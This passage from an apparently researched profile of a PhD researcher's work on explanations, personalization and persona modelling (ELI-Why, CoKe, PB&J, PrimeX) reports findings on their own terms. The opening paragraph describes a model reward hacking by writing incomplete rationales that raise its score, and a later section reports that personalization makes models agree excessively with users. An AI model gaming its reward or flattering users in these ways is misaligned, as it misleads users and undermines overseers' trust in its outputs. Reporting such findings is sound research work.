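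The team then rewarded diversity as well to stop the repetition, but the model began to write incomplete rationales instead. For a question about whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia but didn't mention how hot Venus is, so the rationale still didn't answer the question. This is reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was meant to encourage. Any attempt to train on GEN-U could run into the same problem, because GEN-U tracks human utility only loosely.

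### Newer models and answers about images

Two later preprints returned to the question of when people should trust an explanation. The first, *Believing without Seeing* (2025), is by Keyu He, Tejas Srinivasan, Joshi, Ren, Jesse Thomason and Swayamdipta. It covers vision-language models, which answer questions about images, sometimes for people who cannot see them, such as blind users. The paper argues that explanations alone can persuade these users to believe wrong answers, and that showing a quality score beside each explanation helps them judge.

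They propose two scores. Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that another model verifies against the image. Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation favours the chosen answer over the alternatives. A model estimates how strongly the explanation supports each option, and the score is the chosen answer's share of the total support.

In one example, a model wrongly answers that a photo was taken at noon. Its explanation mentions shadows and a clock, but not the time on the clock. Only half of the details match the photo, so visual fidelity is 0.50. The explanation supports "noon" at 0.98 but also supports "afternoon", the correct answer, at 0.72, which lowers contrastiveness to 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, which is low enough to clearly warn the user.

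The team tested the scores on 100 questions from each of two datasets, with 30 participants per dataset in each condition. Participants saw the question, the model's answer and its explanation, but not the image, and judged whether the answer was correct. On the A-OKVQA dataset, adding the combined score raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and cut the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. A random score did not produce the same gains.

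This work used newer models than the 2023 study, including GPT-4o, but it doesn't update the 17.83% figure. Every participant saw an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help compared with having none. Participants also judged an answer rather than finding one, and the experiment left out "unsure" responses. He and colleagues say the scores still need extensive testing with blind and low-vision users, for whom the work is partly meant.

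### Interpretations as evidence about a model

The second preprint concerns explanations for researchers. In *publications*, Joshi lists a 2025 position paper called "Stop Using Brittle Interpretations", by Isabelle Lee, Emmy Liu, Cathy Jiao, Michael Saxon, Joshi, Dani Yogatama, Fazl Barez and Naomi Saphra. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is probably a revised version, since seven of the eight authors are the same and Saphra is thanked in it for detailed comments.

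The 2026 paper argues that studying a model's internal workings could become a way to evaluate it, alongside test scores. To serve this purpose, a claim about those workings must be falsifiable, reproducible and able to predict how the model will behave on new inputs.

Its main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. Suppose that every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a part of the model that becomes active before each masculine article. This part might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or men, which would not. Both readings fit the training data, so the researcher has to test them on sentences about female doctors or men who aren't doctors.

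Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their three standards and find that none clearly meets them all. Attention, one of the sources of machine rationales in ER-Test, fails all three. These ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and the paper includes no new experiments. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers could predict failures from a model's internals before seeing them, but this is still mostly a hope. They note that different internal explanations can fit the same failure, so a method would also have to show which is right.

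## From explanations to individual users: ELI-Why, Amazon and Apple

In 2024, Joshi told Hsu that the answer to "Why is the sky blue?" should depend on whether a physicist, a layperson or a child is asking. She was already researching whether ChatGPT can understand who it is talking to. She said that it might give a layperson five pages of physics that would make no sense to them.

### ELI-Why: one question, three readers

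Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *ELI-Why*, published in the Findings volume of ACL. The name refers to "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers. The team took 50 "why" questions from an earlier study and had GPT-4 write about 30,000 more. After removing duplicates and questions that only a specialist would ask, they had 13,392, such as "Why do countries have flags?" Of these, 6,217 concern science and technology, and the rest cover subjects such as law, history and culture.

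The team used a person's highest level of education as a stand-in for what they need from an answer. "Elementary school" covers material up to fourth grade, "high school" extends to about the second year of university, and "graduate school" means specialized study after a bachelor's degree. All the intended readers are adults, so ELI-Why does not test answers for a child like the one in Joshi's example.

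Four language models wrote an explanation of each question for each level. The team instructed them to leave out greetings and ornament, because GPT-4 tended to mention "other kids" or playing in the park when writing for the elementary level. For comparison, team members searched the web for explanations of 40 questions. They used the Reddit forum for the elementary level, blogs and general web pages for high school, and research papers for graduate school.

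### What educators and learners thought

In the first study, participants played the part of educators. They read each explanation without knowing its intended reader and chose the level it suited, with three people judging each one. For GPT-4's explanations of 400 questions, the majority choice matched the intended level about half the time, compared with 79% for explanations from the web and 33% expected from random guessing. The participants thought most of GPT-4's explanations suited high school readers.

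The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because the web explanations contained clues about their level that were unrelated to how much a reader would understand. For example, an extract from a research paper looks different from a Reddit post. The team had prompted GPT-4 to avoid such clues.

An automatic measure supports the finding, though. The Flesch Reading Ease score depends only on the length of sentences and words:

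$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Higher scores mean easier text. By convention, text that scores above 90 suits a fifth-grader, text that scores 50 to 60 suits students in the last years of high school, and text that scores 30 to 50 suits college students. The table gives the average for each model.

| Model | Elementary | High school | Graduate |
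|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 53.8 | 45.5 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 60.9 | 46.4 | 34.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 57.6 | 42.4 | 30.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (8B) | 34.4 | 34.6 | 31.0 |

The first three models wrote harder text for more educated readers, while the DeepSeek model barely adjusted. Even GPT-4's elementary explanations were at high school level on average. Its sentences grew by fewer than two words between the elementary and graduate levels, which accounts for only about 1.6 points of the 19-point drop. The rest comes from longer words.

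In the second study, people judged explanations for themselves. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected it to something the reader already knew. Someone who remembers high school physics learns nothing from reading that sunlight hits little bits of air, so the system would show them an explanation from the next level up. If the explanation instead used the term "solar zenith angle" without defining it, the reader would get one from the next level down.

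The participants had an elementary, high school or graduate education, and the graduates had studied either physics or psychology. Each group gave 200 responses about 40 questions. GPT-4 did worst with the physicists, for whom its explanations at their own level were informative on only 19% of questions. The questions are probably responsible for some of this, since a physicist who knows why the sky is blue can't learn a new concept from even a perfect answer. But explanations from the web did better on average in every group, even though the team used only the GPT-4 explanations that the educators had matched to the right level.

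The often-quoted 20% gap between web explanations and GPT-4's is relative, not a difference in percentage points. According to the paper's results, web explanations were 20% more informative, in the sense that 60% is 20% more than 50%. According to the abstract, GPT-4's were 20% less suited to readers, which is a slightly larger gap.

Unlike the 2023 study, this one relied on readers' opinions of an explanation and did not test whether it helped them answer questions. A false explanation could therefore count as informative. Joshi and colleagues note that they tried only simple prompts, that readers could not ask follow-up questions, and that real learners don't fall into three groups. Education is also a rough guide to knowledge, since a physicist may know nothing about flags. The people in both studies saw only explanations from a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the percentages do not describe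 current models.

### Amazon and the scoring of stories

Joshi became an applied scientist intern with Amazon Alexa's natural language generation team in the Boston area in May 2023. *Customizable Fine-Grained Story Evaluation via Chain-of-Keyword Rationalization* (Joshi, Venkatapathy and colleagues, 2025), known as CoKe, probably came from that summer. The paper does not mention the internship, but it describes the work as "mostly done at Amazon". Three of her four coauthors were at the company, and her home page lists no other Amazon internship. CoKe appeared at a workshop on evaluating generated text in July 2025.

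CoKe predicts how readers will rate one aspect of a story, such as its ending or its humour, from 1 to 5. A common approach is to have a model write a rationale and then a rating, repeat this many times and average the ratings. The team argues that the wording of a rationale can distort the rating. In their training data, "I" was twice as common in the most positive rationales as in the most negative ones, because people write "I love". If readers liked every vampire story in the training data, a model may begin its rationale for a bad vampire story with "I", continue with "love" and then give the story a high rating.

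CoKe replaces the rationale with a list of keywords about the story. One model writes many such lists, and a second model rates the story using each list in turn. For a story $s$, an aspect $a$ and keyword lists $K_1$ to $K_N$, the final score is the average

$$\text{score}(s,a) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(s, a, K_i)$$

where $f$ is the second model's rating. The best version used 100 lists. Its scores had a correlation of 0.31 with annotators' ratings, compared with 0.11 for GPT-4 and 0.30 for human raters.

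"Human-level" is a low standard here because the annotators disagreed so much. Even on "heartwarming", the aspect they agreed on most, their score was only 0.37, which counts as poor agreement. The gain from keywords was also much larger over free-text rationales than over no rationale. With the same small models, keywords scored 0.29 and free-text rationales 0.09, but a model that wrote no rationale and averaged over its possible ratings scored 0.25.

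CoKe also generates a free-text rationale for people to read, but the rationale doesn't affect the score and may not be faithful to it. CoKe is designed to match the average opinion of an audience, so it doesn't adapt to individual readers. Joshi turned to that problem at Apple.

### PB&J: guessing a user's reasons

Joshi was a machine learning research intern at Apple in Seattle in the summer of 2024 and returned in May 2025. She worked with Tim Paek and Rik Koncel-Kedziorski. In her August 2025 news item, Joshi attributes the papers PB&J and PrimeX to the first summer, but no source connects a paper to the second.

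Both papers concern personas, descriptions of users that a language model uses to predict their judgments. A persona usually contains demographic details, such as age and education, and some of the person's earlier answers. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (Joshi, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces PB&J ("Psychology of Behavior and Judgments"), a method that adds reasons for those answers.

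The people in the data had not given any reasons, so a language model invents them. For each earlier judgment $j$, the model receives the basic persona $Q$ and instructions $\psi$, and writes a reason $r_j$. The new persona contains the demographics $D$ and each judgment with its reason:

$$r_j = \text{LM}(j, Q, \psi), \qquad Q_\psi = \big(D;\ \{(j, r_j)\}\big)$$

A model then reads this persona and answers new questions as that person. The instructions, or "scaffolds", can require reasons based on life experiences, the Big 5 personality traits or Schwartz's theory of basic values, such as achievement and security. Another scaffold uses Primal World Beliefs, which concern whether the world is good, safe, enticing (interesting and beautiful) and alive (interacting with us on purpose).

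One persona in the paper describes an older man who is somewhat dissatisfied with his job. GPT-4 generated a different plausible explanation for his dissatisfaction with each scaffold, but nobody checked them with him. In the life experiences version, he had moved from manual labour to social work and now resented the paperwork. In the Big 5 version, he was an extrovert whose job lacked social contact. In the Primal World Beliefs version, routine work did not satisfy his curiosity.

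The team tested the method on opinion surveys from 750 people and film ratings from 100. Each persona contained eight earlier judgments, and the model predicted ten new ones per person. The table gives the percentage it predicted correctly.

| Persona | Opinions, GPT-4 | Opinions, Mistral 7B | Films, GPT-4 | Films, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 45.7 | 33.0 | 35.3 | 22.9 |
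| Demographics and judgments | 49.6 | 42.2 | 34.8 | 21.2 |
| The same, with reasoning before each prediction | 49.2 | 31.7 | 30.2 | 24.2 |
| PB&J, no scaffold | 53.7 | 47.0 | 24.8 | 22.4 |
| PB&J, life experiences | 54.1 | 47.6 | 30.5 | 22.4 |
| PB&J, Big 5 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 29.3 |
| PB&J, Schwartz values | 53.5 | 45.0 | 39.9 | 26.7 |
| PB&J, Primal World Beliefs | 54.4 | 45.5 | 38.0 | 30.5 |

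On opinions, every version of PB&J beat the ordinary personas, but the psychological theories used as scaffolds for the reasons added little. GPT-4 got almost all of the gain from reasons written without a scaffold, and Mistral did better with those than with reasons based on any of the three theories. The choice of scaffold mattered much more on films, where GPT-4 did ten points worse with unscaffolded reasons than with demographics and judgments alone.

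The team also asked 100 participants to explain nine of their own opinions. Personas that included these reasons predicted 48.5% of the participants' other answers, compared with 46.7% for personas with reasons invented using Primal World Beliefs and 39.4% for personas with no reasons. The difference between the real and invented reasons was not statistically significant.

That makes PB&J easy to use, but accurate predictions are weak evidence that the invented reasons are true. Joshi and colleagues caution that a generated reason may not be the user's own. This distinction resembles the one between plausible and faithful explanations, except that here the model is explaining a person.

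### PrimeX: asking people for their reasons

Koncel-Kedziorski, Joshi and Paek (2025) built *PrimeX*, a dataset of the reasons people gave for their survey answers. They surveyed 858 US residents in sessions of about 30 minutes. Each person could answer 30 multiple-choice questions from three Pew Research Center surveys, on food and medicine, economic inequality, and America in 2050. Participants also explained nine of their answers in their own words, completed an 18-question survey of Primal World Beliefs and gave demographic details. One participant favoured using animals in research because it had led to vaccines and cancer drugs, while another opposed it because animals have emotions like ours.

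Worldview was related to some opinions. People who see the world as good were more likely to expect children to have a better standard of living, with a correlation of 0.34. This is large for personality research, where the average is about 0.19, but it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in answers. It was also one of the strongest results among the 120 belief-question pairs.

The team then tested how well models could predict a person's other opinions. GPT-4o was right 45.2% of the time when given the person's demographics and nine earlier answers. Adding worldview scores raised this to 46.2%, adding the person's own explanations instead raised it to 48.1%, and adding both raised it to 48.3%. With explanations written by a model trained on other participants' explanations, accuracy was 46.3%, so people's own words had a clearer advantage here than in the PB&J pilot.

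These gains nearly vanished when the model had to predict opinions on new topics. Given answers about food and medicine, GPT-4o correctly predicted 39.8% of answers about inequality and the future, and adding all the extra information raised this only to 40.7%. This is disappointing because the main appeal of knowing someone's worldview is that it should help predict their opinions on other subjects.

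The paper also reports that a trained model could predict parts of a person's worldview from their opinions and explanations. For belief in a good world, its mean squared error fell from 0.56 to 0.46. But the standard deviation of those scores was 0.68, so guessing the average for everybody would also give an error of about 0.46. The result for belief in a safe world is more convincing, because the error was 0.69, compared with about 0.81 for guessing the average.

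Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues measured how much each explanation helped by the change in the log-probability that a model assigned to the person's real answers. The average gain was 0.024, or roughly a 2% rise in probability, and some explanations made the predictions worse. The most helpful explanations were more than twice as long as the least helpful. The sample had too few men and Latino respondents and too many people with degrees, so the results may not hold for the US population.

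### Other collaborations, fellowships and service

Amulet, led by Sahana Ramnath, was accepted to the main EMNLP conference in 2025. Joshi describes it as work on evaluating preferences in multi-turn conversations between people and AI. The "LLM juries" in its subtitle are language models acting as judges.

OATH-Frames, led by Jaspreet Ranjit, used language models to help study online attitudes towards homelessness. It won an Outstanding Paper Award at EMNLP 2024, and Joshi calls it her "first truly interdisciplinary work". Ranjit, a PhD student of Swayamdipta, studies how language models and experts can work together on social problems.

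Joshi has held three fellowships during her PhD: a USC Annenberg fellowship, the Amazon ML PhD Fellowship (2023–24) and the Apple Scholars in AI/ML fellowship (2024). Apple chose 21 students worldwide that year and offered them funding, a mentor and internships. Joshi told Hsu that she most looked forward to having a mentor in industry, who would help her ground her work "in something that people actually use". She co-led the Delhi chapter of Women Who Code for more than five years and is an organizer of NLP with Friends.

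### The risks of personalization

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, a preprint from August 2026, reports tests of 13 models given user profiles and stored memories. This information made the models more likely to agree excessively with users, narrowed the range of what they offered, and led them to bring up irrelevant personal details.

The effects of personalization on people are less clear. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had a written profile of the user, and some had neither. How close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it depended more on repeated use than on personalization, but personalization did affect how they sought advice and shared information.

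Joshi's papers at Apple do not test for these problems. They measure whether a model can predict what a person thinks, an ability that could also help it flatter that person. PB&J warns about privacy and misuse, while PrimeX presents richer personas as a way to reduce stereotyping. Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues state that they assume knowing users better will lead to better experiences. ELI-Why carries less of this risk because it adapts explanations to what readers know, not what they believe.

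### Present position

In a May 2026 copy of her home page, Joshi calls herself a fifth-year PhD candidate and describes her research as "human-centered AI alignment", with an emphasis on personalization. Alignment often means making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. Joshi says she studies how these systems can adapt to individual users through interaction and become better partners in learning and exploration.

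She passed her qualifying exams in October 2023 and became a PhD candidate. In April 2024 she told Hsu that she had not decided whether to go into industry and that "every avenue is open". She is not on the INK Lab alumni list, which runs to spring 2026. An undated page on the website of USC's Information Sciences Institute lists her as a research assistant. The latest dated evidence of her position is the May 2026 copy of her home page, which mentions no thesis defence or new job.
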